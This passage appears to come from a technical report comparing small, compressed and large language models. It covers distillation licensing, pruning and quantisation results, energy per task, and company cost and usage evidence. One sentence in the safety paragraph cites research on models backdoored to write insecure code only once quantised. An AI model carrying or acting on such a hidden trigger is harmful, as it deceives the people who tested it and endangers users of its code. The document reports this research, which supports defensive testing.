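Whether a company may use a hosted model as the teacher also depends on the provider's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have both prohibited customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with theirs. A classifier for a shop's own mail hardly competes with a general assistant, but a small assistant that the shop sells to others might. These terms vary between providers and change over time, so a company should check its contract before logging calls for training.

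Anthropic has complained that rivals used millions of queries to learn from Claude. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether that is theft if copyright doesn't protect a model's outputs. Even if it isn't theft, a customer who breaks the provider's terms can still lose access or face a claim for breach of contract.

The dispute has also become political. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, criticises the US government for accepting it as fair use when American labs train on the world's writing, while calling it a "malicious attack" when Chinese labs train on American models' outputs. If providers respond by hiding more of their models' reasoning and probabilities from rival developers, ordinary customers will find distillation harder too.

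A company can avoid these restrictions by using an open-weight teacher whose licence allows distillation. It can also read the teacher's probabilities, which on-policy distillation requires. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly permits training other models on its outputs.

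## Pruning and quantisation experiments

Distillation needs a small model to train, and a developer can make one by pruning, which removes parts of a large model. Quantisation keeps every parameter but stores it with fewer bits. Both methods work on models of any size, so when a small model is compared with a large one, either can benefit from them.

### Choosing which weights to remove

The oldest pruning rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero and ignores the inputs they multiply. If a weight of 0.5 usually receives an input of 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 usually receives an input of 2, the larger weight adds 0.05 to the layer's output and the smaller one adds 0.2. Magnitude pruning still removes the smaller weight. An activation-weighted rule removes the larger one instead, because it ranks weights by their size multiplied by the typical size of their inputs.

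Another rule estimates how much the model's loss, its error on sample text, would change if a weight were removed. A rough estimate is the weight multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Computing gradients for a large model takes a lot of memory and time.

Two methods from 2023 made pruning practical for large language models. SparseGPT, by Frantar and Alistarh, prunes a model layer by layer and adjusts the remaining weights to change each layer's output as little as possible. It removed half the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on one GPU, with almost no loss in text prediction. Wanda, by Sun and colleagues, scores each weight by its magnitude times the size of its input activations, removes the lowest-scoring weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Removing half the weights of LLaMA 7B raised perplexity (a measure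 of prediction error) from 5.7 to 7.2 with SparseGPT, 7.3 with Wanda and 17.3 with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights.

### Why scattered zeros save little time

SparseGPT and Wanda can leave zeros scattered anywhere in a matrix. GPUs multiply matrices in dense blocks, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Software can save memory by storing only the nonzero weights, plus one bit per position to mark where they belong. With half of the 16-bit weights removed, this takes 9 bits per original weight instead of 16. But the GPU then has to unpack the weights before using them, which can take as much time as reading less data saves.

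NVIDIA's GPUs since the A100 can skip zeros if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The doubled arithmetic rate on the H100's data sheet depends on this pattern. The pattern restricts which weights can be removed, so accuracy falls more than with unrestricted pruning. Pruning LLaMA 7B to this pattern with Wanda raises its perplexity to 11.5, and Sun and colleagues measured a speed-up of only 1.24 times for the whole model.

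Removing whole attention heads, channels or layers leaves a smaller model made of ordinary matrices, which runs faster on any processor without special software. Removing half the layers halves the KV cache and roughly halves the arithmetic and the weights the model reads. However, this kind of pruning removes useful weights along with useless ones, so the model needs retraining.

### NVIDIA's Minitron models

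Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, developed NVIDIA's method, Minitron. It has three steps:

1. Run 1,024 text samples through the large model and score each head, neuron and channel by the size of its output. Score each layer by how much predictions worsen without it, or by how much it changes its input.
2. Remove the parts with the lowest scores.
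3. Retrain the smaller model to match the original model's probabilities, as in distillation.

*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to models from Meta and Mistral. The table gives the models' scores on general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K) before they were trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Knowledge | Mathematics |
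|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 | 15.6B | 8 trillion | 66.6 | 48.5 |
| Pruned from it | 8.3B | 94 billion | 63.8 | 51.3 |
| Nemotron-3, trained from scratch | 8.5B | 3.8 trillion | 54.7 | 24.0 |
| Mistral NeMo | 12.2B | not published | 69.0 | 56.4 |
| Pruned from it | 8.4B | 380 billion | 69.5 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 15 trillion | 65.3 | 48.6 |
| Pruned from it, narrower layers | 4.5B | 94 billion | 60.5 | 41.2 |
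| Pruned from it, half the layers | 4.5B | 94 billion | 58.7 | 16.8 |

The pruned 8.3-billion-parameter model scored higher than Nemotron-3 after training on a fortieth as many tokens. But Nemotron-3 is an older model, so the pruned model's newer training data may explain part of the difference. The factor of 40 also excludes the tokens used to train the large model from which the smaller one was pruned. Muralidharan and colleagues report that pruning reduced the computation needed to train a family of three models, with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters, by a factor of 1.8.

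How much a model degrades immediately after pruning is a poor guide to how well it will perform after retraining. Muralidharan and colleagues found that a model pruned of only neurons and heads at first imitated the original better than one that had also lost channels, but did worse after both were retrained on 1.8 billion tokens. The team therefore retrained each candidate design briefly before choosing one.

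The two pruned versions of Llama have the same number of parameters but differ in speed. On an H100, the version with half the layers processed 2.7 times as many requests as the original, and the narrower version 1.8 times as many. This difference fits the earlier calculation of cache sizes. Halving the layers halves the cache, while the narrower version's cache stays the same size because it keeps all 32 layers and all eight key-value heads in each. Both pruned versions also ran with a batch size of 64, compared with 32 for the original, which contributed to their speed-ups. The faster version was much worse at mathematics, although training it to follow instructions narrowed that gap.

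Pruning costs far more than fine-tuning. Sreenivas and colleagues had no access to Meta's training data, so they first trained the original Llama on about 100 billion tokens of their own. That step and the retraining take about 8.8 × 10^21 operations by Busbridge and colleagues' formula. At 40% of an H100's peak rate and $3 an hour, this costs about $18,500, compared with about $8 for one pass of fine-tuning on 100,000 short examples. Most companies will therefore do better to download and fine-tune a model that someone else has pruned. Such models may also be available for less widely used languages. *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, a 2026 report, applies the recipe to a Polish-language model.

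### Later pruned models

In later work, NVIDIA often prunes a model just enough to fit a particular card. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a 56-billion-parameter model that, at 4 bits, takes up 29.5 of a consumer card's 32 gigabytes. Pruning it to 47 billion parameters increases the space left for the cache from 2.5 to about 7 gigabytes and makes the model 1.2 times as fast. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports pruning a model from 12 to 9 billion parameters so that it can handle 128,000 tokens on a 22-gigabyte card. The pruned model runs three to six times as fast as Qwen3-8B when writing long outputs, but the two models have different architectures, so the difference in speed can't be attributed to pruning.

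A developer can also train several sizes at once. In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) obtained 9- and 6-billion-parameter models from a 12-billion one using 110 billion tokens in total. They estimate that the earlier method would have needed 750 billion, mostly to try out designs. The 12-, 9- and 6-billion models averaged 77.4, 76.0 and 70.6 on six reasoning tests, so removing the first 3 billion parameters lowered the average by 1.4 points and removing the next 3 billion lowered it by 5.4. Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba trained separately, averaged 72.7.

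In mixture-of-experts models, removing experts saves memory but does not necessarily save time. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) explains that a model with a quarter of its experts removed still uses the same number of experts for each token, so a single request takes about as long as before. Narrowing the experts instead reduces the work per token. In *TENP*'s (2026) tests on a Qwen model at 50% pruning, total throughput rose by 47% with narrower experts and by 41% with whole experts removed.

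A gain in tokens per second can also disappear if the pruned model gives longer answers. Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, cut OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 88 billion parameters and retrained it on 84 billion tokens. On eight H100s, the pruned model produced 1.63 times as many tokens per second as the original with long contexts and 1.22 times as many with short ones. After accounting for answer length, the gain in requests completed was at most 1.29 times at equal reasoning settings. On a single H100, the pruned model produced tokens 2.82 times as fast, because the original left so little memory free that it could often serve only one request at a time.

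Pruning can let a large model match the throughput of a much smaller one. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model pruned from 121 to 75 billion parameters, and from 12.8 to 9.3 billion active ones. This doubled a server's output at a fixed speed per user. The pruned model completed as many requests per minute as NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nano, which has only 3.5 billion active parameters but produces longer answers. The comparison favoured the pruned model because it drafted several tokens at a time and Nano did not.

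### How quantisation works

Quantisation replaces each weight with a small whole number and stores one shared scale for a block of weights. With 4 bits and whole numbers from −7 to 7:

scale = largest weight in the block, ignoring its sign / 7

stored number = weight / scale, rounded

restored weight = stored number × scale

| Original weight | Divided by the scale (0.1) | Stored number | Restored weight |
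|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

One unusually large weight can make rounding less accurate for the rest of its block. If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1 and the other three would all become zero. Software therefore uses small blocks, often of 32 weights. It can also run sample text through the model to find the weights that receive the largest inputs, then round those most carefully. Activation-weighted pruning uses the same idea.

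An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and 4 GB at 4 bits, not counting the quantisation scales. Real files are somewhat larger. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an "8-bit" format that takes 8.5 bits per weight and a "4-bit" file of one model that takes 4.88 because it keeps some weights at 6 bits. At 4.88 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 4.9 GB.

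Developers can also quantise the KV cache and the activations, which are the numbers that pass between layers. Each choice speeds up a different part of a request.

| Stored with fewer bits | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | No faster, sometimes slower | Faster in small batches |
| Weights and activations | Faster, if the GPU has circuits for the format | Faster in small and large batches |
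| KV cache | Little change | Faster with long contexts, and more requests fit |

Quantising only the weights reduces the data the GPU reads, but the GPU still converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying. On an H100, this raises the maximum decoding speed for a single request to Llama 3 8B from 209 tokens a second at 16 bits per weight to about 690 at 4.88 bits. The arithmetic takes as long as before, so it becomes the bottleneck at a batch of about 90 requests instead of 300, ignoring the cache. At batches of 300 or more, quantising only the weights speeds up decoding only by leaving more memory for caches.

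Eight-bit weights and activations usually reduce accuracy only slightly, and they reduced energy use by 27% on average in Yang and Armour's tests. Preserving accuracy is harder with four-bit activations. In *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026), converting a 30-billion-parameter model to NVIDIA's 4-bit format reduced average accuracy by 4.1%. Another 5 billion tokens of distillation cut the loss to about 2.2%.

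### Energy use of quantised agents

Quantisation can lower the energy per token without lowering the energy per finished task, because a compressed model may fail more often or generate more tokens. Abkin and colleagues at Texas A&M University tested this in October 2026. They ran 4-bit and 8-bit versions of two models on an A100, one request at a time. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 3.3 billion active parameters, and Devstral Small 2 is a dense model with 24 billion parameters.

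The models worked as agents on 29 tasks, from answering a question about a sales database to repairing a fault in a software library. A program hidden from the agent checked each result. The researchers measured the energy the GPU and main processors used during every attempt, including tool use and waiting, and calculated the energy per finished task.

The 4-bit versions used 6–16% less energy per token, but they did not reliably use less per finished task. With a limit of 24 responses per attempt, the 4-bit version of Qwen used 17% more energy per finished task on average. With a limit of 250, the 4-bit versions of Qwen and Devstral each used 8% less on average. None of these three differences is clearly distinguishable from zero.

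Both versions of Qwen answered one database question correctly in all ten attempts, but the 4-bit version used 29% more energy per finished task. It used 14% less energy per token but needed 59% more tokens. Energy use outside the model calls grew less than proportionally, which contributes a factor of 0.94, so the overall ratio is 0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 = 1.29. In six of the ten attempts, the 4-bit version left off a closing brace and had to resubmit an answer that was already correct. A company could avoid these resubmissions by having the server enforce the output format.

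In each of the three tests, the 4-bit version used clearly more energy than the 8-bit version on three tasks, with a median excess of 66% and a maximum of 250%. Selecting the tasks with the largest gaps exaggerates those gaps, so Abkin and colleagues chose tasks using half of the runs and measured the gap in the other half. In the two Qwen tests, the median excess fell to 31% and 45%. For Devstral, the 8-bit version still used less energy in only two of five cases, so the evidence for that model is weak.

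Lower precision did not always reduce reliability either. With the higher limit, Qwen's 4-bit version completed 45 of 89 software repair attempts, while the 8-bit version completed 26. Nearly half of that difference came from a single repair task. A 16-bit version of Qwen used 31% more energy per token than the 8-bit version. It also used 14% more per completed task, but that difference could be due to chance.

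The most dependable benefit of 4-bit quantisation in this study is lower memory use. Qwen takes about 19 GB at 4 bits and 32 GB at 8, so a company may be able to buy a cheaper card even if its electricity bill stays the same. The energy results might differ on a busy server, because all the tests ran without batching.

### Damage that average scores hide

Compression harms some abilities more than others. After training to follow instructions, the narrower pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 80 on school mathematics, close to the original's 84, but only 47 on the programming test HumanEval, compared with the original's 73. Taghibakhshi and colleagues pruned their 30-billion-parameter model to 12 billion, which lowered its score on competition mathematics from 89 to 79 and its success rate in handling airline bookings from 43% to 25%. A company that looked only at the mathematics scores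 would underestimate the damage in both cases.

Small errors accumulate over long outputs. If compression raises the error rate per step from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of getting 500 steps right falls from 61% to 37%, while the score on a test with one-step answers hardly changes. Compression can also reduce accuracy on long inputs. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala and colleagues (2025) found an average accuracy loss of only 0.8% at 8 bits, but losses of up to 59% on some long-context tasks at 4 bits. The losses tended to be larger for languages other than English.

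Abkin and colleagues cite two further studies of agents. In one, 4-bit quantisation lowered accuracy by 10–15% on realistic tasks such as simulated science experiments. In the other, a quantised agent could succeed as often as before but make more failed tool calls, so measuring only its success rate would miss the extra failures.

Automatic tests can also miss damage that people notice. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio et al., 2024) found that a 1.7% average drop on automatic tests in Japanese corresponded to a 16% drop in human ratings. Performance fell most in languages with non-Latin scripts. A company that serves customers in several languages should therefore have native speakers compare the compressed model's answers with the original's.

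The effect of compression on a model's safety depends on the method and the degree of compression. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) tested compressed models for faults such as bias, toxic output and leaks of private data. Models quantised to 4 bits behaved much like the originals, while 3-bit models and models with half their weights removed did worse. Attackers can also exploit the rounding used in quantisation. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) describes models built to behave normally at full precision but, for example, write insecure code once quantised. Safety tests should therefore use the exact model file that will run in production.

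### A compressed large model against a small one

Comparing a small model with an uncompressed large one can overstate the small model's advantage. Llama 3 70B at 8 bits left only 10 GB of an H100 for caches, and the 8-billion-parameter model produced 18 times as many tokens on the same card. At 4.88 bits per weight, the large model takes 43 GB and leaves 37 GB for caches, enough for 113 simultaneous requests instead of 30. Compressing the small model to the same precision barely helps it, because its weights already took up little of the card. By the same calculation as before, the small model's advantage falls from 18 times to about 5.

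The Star Elastic models can be compared on accuracy at similar memory use. The table's accuracy figures are estimates. Each is a model's average over nine published scores at 16 bits, multiplied by the share of accuracy that Taghibakhshi and colleagues report the compressed version retains.

| Model | Bits | Memory | Estimated average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | 4 | 18.7 GB | 64 |
| 23B | 8 | 23.7 GB | 62 |
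| 12B | 16 | 23.2 GB | 55 |
| 23B | 4 | 14.1 GB | 62 |
| 12B | 8 | 13.0 GB | 55 |
| 12B | 4 | 8.0 GB | 53 |

The 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits scores about nine points higher than the 12-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and needs less memory. Part of the gap may arise because NVIDIA made the smaller model by pruning the larger one, and a separately trained 12-billion-parameter model might do better. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2023) reports a similar result from more than 35,000 experiments on older models. For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits was almost always more accurate than a smaller one at higher precision, but this advantage did not extend to 3 bits.

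Models that take up the same amount of memory can run at different speeds. A dense 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and an 8-billion-parameter one at 16 bits both take about 16 GB, so a GPU needs about the same time to read the weights of either and, when serving one request at a time, generates text at about the same rate. But the larger model does four times as much arithmetic per token, so if only its weights are quantised, it takes about four times as long to process a prompt. This matters for tasks such as sorting mail, where nearly all the work is processing the prompt. Quantising the smaller model to 4 bits as well would let it fit on a phone or a much cheaper GPU.

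These comparisons cover general models. A small model fine-tuned for a narrow task can beat an uncompressed large model on that task, and may also beat a compressed one, but a company can fine-tune the compressed model too. QLoRA, a method published in 2023, trains an adapter on top of 4-bit weights and can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB card. A company that already has training examples and a card of that size should therefore include a compressed larger model in its tests.

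Compression can't make a large general model as small as the smallest classifiers. BERT's 110 million parameters take up 0.22 GB at 16 bits each. A 70-billion-parameter model would have to average a fortieth of a bit per parameter to fit in the same space.

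## Evidence from companies

Companies that use smaller models in production can report how customers respond and what the models cost to run on all their traffic, neither of which benchmarks can measure. But the strength of these accounts varies greatly, and most come from people who benefit from a good result.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The strongest evidence comes from randomised live tests, often called A/B tests. The company randomly assigns each user to the old system or the new one and compares the two groups over the same weeks. Holidays and advertising affect both groups alike, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the system. The result applies only to the two systems tested, so a test without a large general model can't show whether a small model matches one.

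| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | Who gains from a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised live test | Effect on users, compared with the old system | Companies have little reason to publish failures | The engineers and their employer |
| Before-and-after account | Total change in cost | Several things change at once, including prices | The team that made the change |
| Executive's statement | What the company decided | Usually no method or baseline | Shareholders, or the sales department |
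| Survey or platform data | Shares among one group of customers | Leaves out everyone else | The platform, through publicity |
| Forecast | What the forecaster expects | No test until the date arrives | Firms that sell advice |

### LinkedIn's job and people search

*Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search* (Behdin, Song and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest accounts of a small specialised model in production. LinkedIn members can describe the job they want in ordinary words. A retrieval system first collects jobs whose meaning is similar to the request. A ranking model then reads the request with each job and estimates the probability that they match. It generates no text, so its only work is processing the input (prefill). The ranker must be able to score 3.15 million pairs a second, and the engineers required 95% of requests to finish within half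 a second.

LinkedIn started with a 7-billion-parameter model that grades matches by LinkedIn's own rules, and distilled it into a ranker with 0.6 billion parameters. The company then removed half the neurons in the ranker's feed-forward networks and its last eight layers, which left 375 million parameters. A separate 1.7-billion-parameter model summarises the job descriptions in advance, shortening them by 93%. LinkedIn used reinforcement learning to train this model to write short summaries that leave the ranker's output unchanged.

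In offline tests, one H100 scored 330 pairs a second with the original ranker, 420 with the pruned one, and 1,530 with the pruned one and short descriptions. Removing 38% of the parameters therefore raised throughput by 27%, while shortening the text multiplied it by 3.6. Quality fell from 0.895 to 0.879 on nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for good results near the top of a list. (If only one result is relevant, the list scores 1 with it in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third.)

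LinkedIn ran two live tests, each against retrieval alone.

| Change compared with retrieval alone | First ranker, 0.5B, uncompressed | Compressed ranker, 375M |
|---|---|---|
| Poor matches in the top ten | −19.8% | −26.7% |
| nDCG of the top ten | +5.5% | +8.5% |
| Weekly active users of job search | not significant | +1.5% |
| Jobs that users dismissed | not significant | −7.2% |

The first two rows partly measure how well the ranker imitates its teacher, because the teacher also supplied the labels for the test. The last two rows record what people did, so they are better evidence of a benefit. The compressed ranker did better in its test than the larger ranker did in a separate test, probably because the compressed one started from a newer base model.

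The tests show that a small model improved the search and that compression made it fast enough to launch widely. Neither test included a large general model, so they don't show whether the small model matched one. Even the uncompressed small ranker was too slow for a wide launch, so Behdin and colleagues couldn't compare it directly with the compressed one in live use.

*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which also covers searches for people and replaced an older ranker that was not a language model. At the same half-second limit, one H100 scored 290 jobs a second from full text and 2,200 with pruning and summaries. The newest ranker scores 22,000 because it reads a few lists of numbers, computed in advance, instead of each job's text. It has 0.6 billion parameters, more than the pruned ranker, but is ten times as fast. For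 this kind of work, input length affected speed far more than model size did.

The accuracy figures come closer to testing whether a small model can match a larger one. A larger specialised teacher scored 0.948 on nDCG, the small ranker reading full text scored 0.943, and the newest ranker scored 0.924. In live use, the new system cut poor matches in job search by 47% compared with the older ranker. LinkedIn also reports that daily users have risen by more than 1.2% since the launch. This is weaker evidence than the earlier tests unless it also comes from a comparison with a control group.

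LinkedIn has directly replaced large general models with a smaller one for grading the quality of its search results. It distilled the best available models into an 8-billion-parameter model that makes tens of millions of assessments a day. The smaller model's agreement is 0.77 with people and 0.81 with its teacher, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These figures can't establish that it is as accurate as its teacher without the teacher's own agreement with people.

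At $3 an hour, a card that scores 2,000 pairs a second costs $0.42 per million pairs. Pairs average 220 tokens after summarising, so a million would cost $22 in input alone on GPT-6 Luna, before any discount for repeated text. The specialised ranker is therefore about 50 times cheaper than even a small general model, provided that the cards stay busy. LinkedIn has enough traffic to need about 1,600 such cards at full load, while the company in the earlier break-even example had trouble keeping one busy.

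### Two smaller cases and partial retreats

Another LinkedIn feature tells members how well they fit a job. *LANTERN* (2025) reports that engineers replaced the feature's 1.5-billion-parameter classifier with a 0.4-billion-parameter one based on a newer BERT-style model. Each A100 could then handle four times as many requests, close to the ratio of the parameter counts, and accuracy in offline tests barely changed. But LinkedIn kept the larger model as a fallback for requests in several languages.

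*Improving Pinterest Search Relevance Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Pinterest used a large language model to label search results, then trained a smaller model on up to 30 million of those labels. In a live test, the new system raised nDCG over the first 20 results by 2.18%, as judged by human raters, and more searches ended with users taking a significant action. According to Behdin and colleagues, Pinterest deployed a small feed-forward network because a language model was too hard to serve at that scale. Pinterest therefore uses the large model only to produce training data.

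Companies that give up on a small model have little reason to announce it, and clear cases are hard to find. Partial reversals, such as LinkedIn's fallback, are more common. According to 锦缎's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), the legal software company Harvey gives everyday work to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which can pass tasks it classifies as too hard to Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 is the cheaper of the two, but it is also a large general model.

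### The move to cheaper models in 2026

Many companies overspent on AI early in 2026 and then looked for savings. Most switched from the most expensive general models to cheaper general ones. Such a switch can show that a company was paying for more ability than it needed, but only a switch to a small specialised model gives direct evidence of how such models compare with large general ones.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers in June, according to 观察者网's *又一美国科技巨头，悄然转向中国大模型* (2026). The two models replaced Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models for routine work, such as reviewing code and summarising documents. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said that spending had fallen by nearly half while token use kept growing, but he published no amounts. Coinbase runs the models on its own servers, and it is unclear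 whether the saving accounts for the cost of those servers.

Better caching may explain much of the fall. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* reports that Coinbase raised its cache hit rate from 5% to 60%. If the hit rate is the share of input tokens read from the cache, and a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, the average price of input falls by 52% without any change of model.

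Armstrong also predicted that within 12 to 18 months, 80% of work would move to models that are 99% cheaper, Digital Today reported in June. Since the cheapest hosted models already cost almost 99% less per token than the most expensive, his prediction could come true without any company training a specialised model.

Uber used up its annual AI budget within the first months of the year. In its engineering account, Uber reports that the cost per 1,000 model requests has since fallen by almost 34% from its peak, and the cost per session by 52%. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, thinks that open models brought the biggest saving. However, according to Uber's caption, these figures hold the model constant, which would rule out that explanation. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) lists several other measures, including a limit of 400,000 tokens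 per session. Uber also kept prompts in the cache for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often leave a session idle for more than five minutes.

An executive quoted by Gergely said the cost of some AI tasks at AT&T, such as coding, fell by "as much as 56%" while quality fell by 2%. Gergely overstates this saving by writing that AT&T cut its AI bill by 56%. AT&T still uses the most advanced models to generate complex code.

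Cursor, which makes a code editor, compared the cost of building a web browser from scratch with different models. The work cost just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 and $1,339 with Cursor's own model, Composer, working alongside Claude Opus 4.8, according to 锦缎's account of a Wall Street Journal report. This is one project, Cursor sells Composer, and the comparison doesn't measure whether the two browsers worked equally well. Composer specialises in code, but it probably isn't small, since Composer 2 builds on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to 观察者网. If the saving is real, it is evidence for specialisation rather than small size.

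Pinterest's chief executive, William Ready, told investors that the company uses its own compact models for specific purposes, as well as open models that it trains further on its own data. The open models cost less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed ones, and Ready said they performed better for Pinterest's uses. He gave no accuracy figures or model sizes, and the cost comparison does not include the compact models.

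Calix, a broadband technology company, argues most explicitly for small specialised models. *Bigger AI models aren't always better* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company has released an open-weight model for communications work and plans to add "Gems", models for narrower network tasks, in 2027. Shane Eleniak, its chief product officer, compares the choice to hiring a specialist mechanic instead of a generalist with manuals. Calix has a product to sell, and Eleniak gives no figures for cost or accuracy, so this example shows little more than that a supplier expects demand.

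Promotions make all these savings harder to interpret. Pylon, which sells customer-service software, received about $1.6 million in free tokens from one AI provider in 2026, according to 锦缎. Whichever model a company uses, its bill can fall because a provider wants to keep it as a customer.

### What usage data show and miss

OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of models from different providers. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They count models below 15 billion parameters as small, those from 15 to 70 billion as medium and the rest as large. Among open models, small ones lost share over the year while medium and large ones gained, even though developers kept releasing new small models. Together, open models of all sizes reached about a third of total traffic.

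The researchers warn that this may not reflect the wider market, because companies often run small models themselves, and OpenRouter's data doesn't include that use. Total use of small models could have grown while their share on the platform fell. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, also questions the finding, noting that models of this size are designed to run efficiently.

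Counting tokens also gives little weight to the tasks that suit small models best. Programming requests on OpenRouter often exceed 20,000 input tokens. If a company uses a small model to sort 40 customer messages of 500 tokens each and sends one 20,000-token programming request to a large model, the small model handles 98% of the requests but only half of the tokens. OpenRouter's usage is also unlikely to resemble a typical company's, because role-play and storytelling accounted for about half of the tokens that open models processed.

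Private use of small models, which doesn't appear in the usage data, could be very large. LinkedIn's job ranker must be able to score 3.15 million pairs a second, at about 220 tokens each, or some 60 trillion tokens a day at full load. If the average load were a tenth of that, it would process about 180 trillion tokens a month. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* puts OpenRouter's later traffic at about 250 trillion tokens a month across all models and customers. One small model at one company may therefore process about 70% as many tokens as all the models on OpenRouter combined.

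Later figures show a shift to cheaper models but not to small ones. Sacra attributes OpenRouter's growth to developers moving easy and medium-difficulty work to cheap open models, especially Chinese ones. Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from under 2% to over 40% in the year to April 2026, according to Guancha (观察者网).

Ramp, which handles corporate spending, has a different group of customers, and only 3.6% of them use open or Chinese models, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. The share of usage going to the most advanced models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, as companies turned to mid-priced models such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. Small models were losing share on OpenRouter in 2025, and the 2026 figures don't show whether that has changed, because they are broken down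 by price or origin rather than model size.

### Gartner's forecast

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted in April 2025 that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose large language models. It expects the small models to be faster and cheaper, and more accurate on tasks that require knowledge of a particular business. Its announcement gives no method or current ratio, and doesn't define "usage volume", which could mean requests, tokens or the number of models in service.

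In July 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that by 2027 more than half of the generative models companies use will be specialised for an industry or business function, up from 1% in 2024. This category includes models of any size. Gartner estimated spending on specialised models at $1.1 billion in 2025, out of $14.2 billion for all generative models.

That 8% share of spending is consistent with the threefold forecast. If specialised models cost a 36th as much per unit of use, companies would already be using them about three times more than general models. Spending on models also excludes those that companies train themselves from free open weights.

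Public evidence so far gives the forecast little support. The companies that cut costs in 2026 mostly chose cheaper general models, and falling prices for small general models gave companies less reason to train their own. However, the forecast may already have come true if ranking models like LinkedIn's count as small specialised models and usage is measured in requests. Unless those terms are defined, it will still be unclear at the end of 2027 whether the forecast was right.

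### Whether cheaper inference saves anything in total

People tend to use more of something when it becomes cheaper. This rebound can cancel some or all of the saving. If total use of the resource rises, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption.

In data up to mid-2026, total corporate spending on AI rose while token prices fell. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, cites the consultancy Bain's finding that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450%. Spending would therefore have risen to 5.5 / 2 = 2.75 times its earlier level. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported the same trend in March, from Ramp's data.

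Use would have grown even at constant prices, so not all of this growth is rebound. Bain's analysts note that companies move to newer models rather than keeping the old ones and spending less, and that agents use more tokens per request as they take on harder tasks. At Uber, the number of people using AI tools more than quadrupled. Gergely reports that Uber's total AI cost has stayed flat since March, so growth in use has offset the whole saving, but lower prices may have caused only part of that growth.

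The evidence from late summer suggests a smaller rebound. The price that businesses on Ramp paid fell by 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. Roytburg reports that the top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Since the start of that month, the average price had fallen by 38% for OpenAI's models and 22% for Anthropic's. If the top spenders' prices fell within that range, their token use per employee rose by 15% to 45%, which offset more than half of the saving from lower prices, but not all of it. Coinbase also reports lower spending despite rising use.

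Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. At that rate, halving the price would raise use by less than 5%, and rebound would hardly matter. But better models both cost more and attract more users, so the comparison hides the effect of cutting a single model's price. The researchers also see signs of the Jevons paradox among cheap, capable models, where total use rose sharply as prices fell.

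A price cut that comes mostly out of the provider's margin can save customers money while raising total energy use. After July's 80% cut in the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, customers would have to use five times as many tokens to spend as much as before. If energy per token fell by 20%, as OpenAI's serving costs did, a 25% increase in use would cancel the energy saving.

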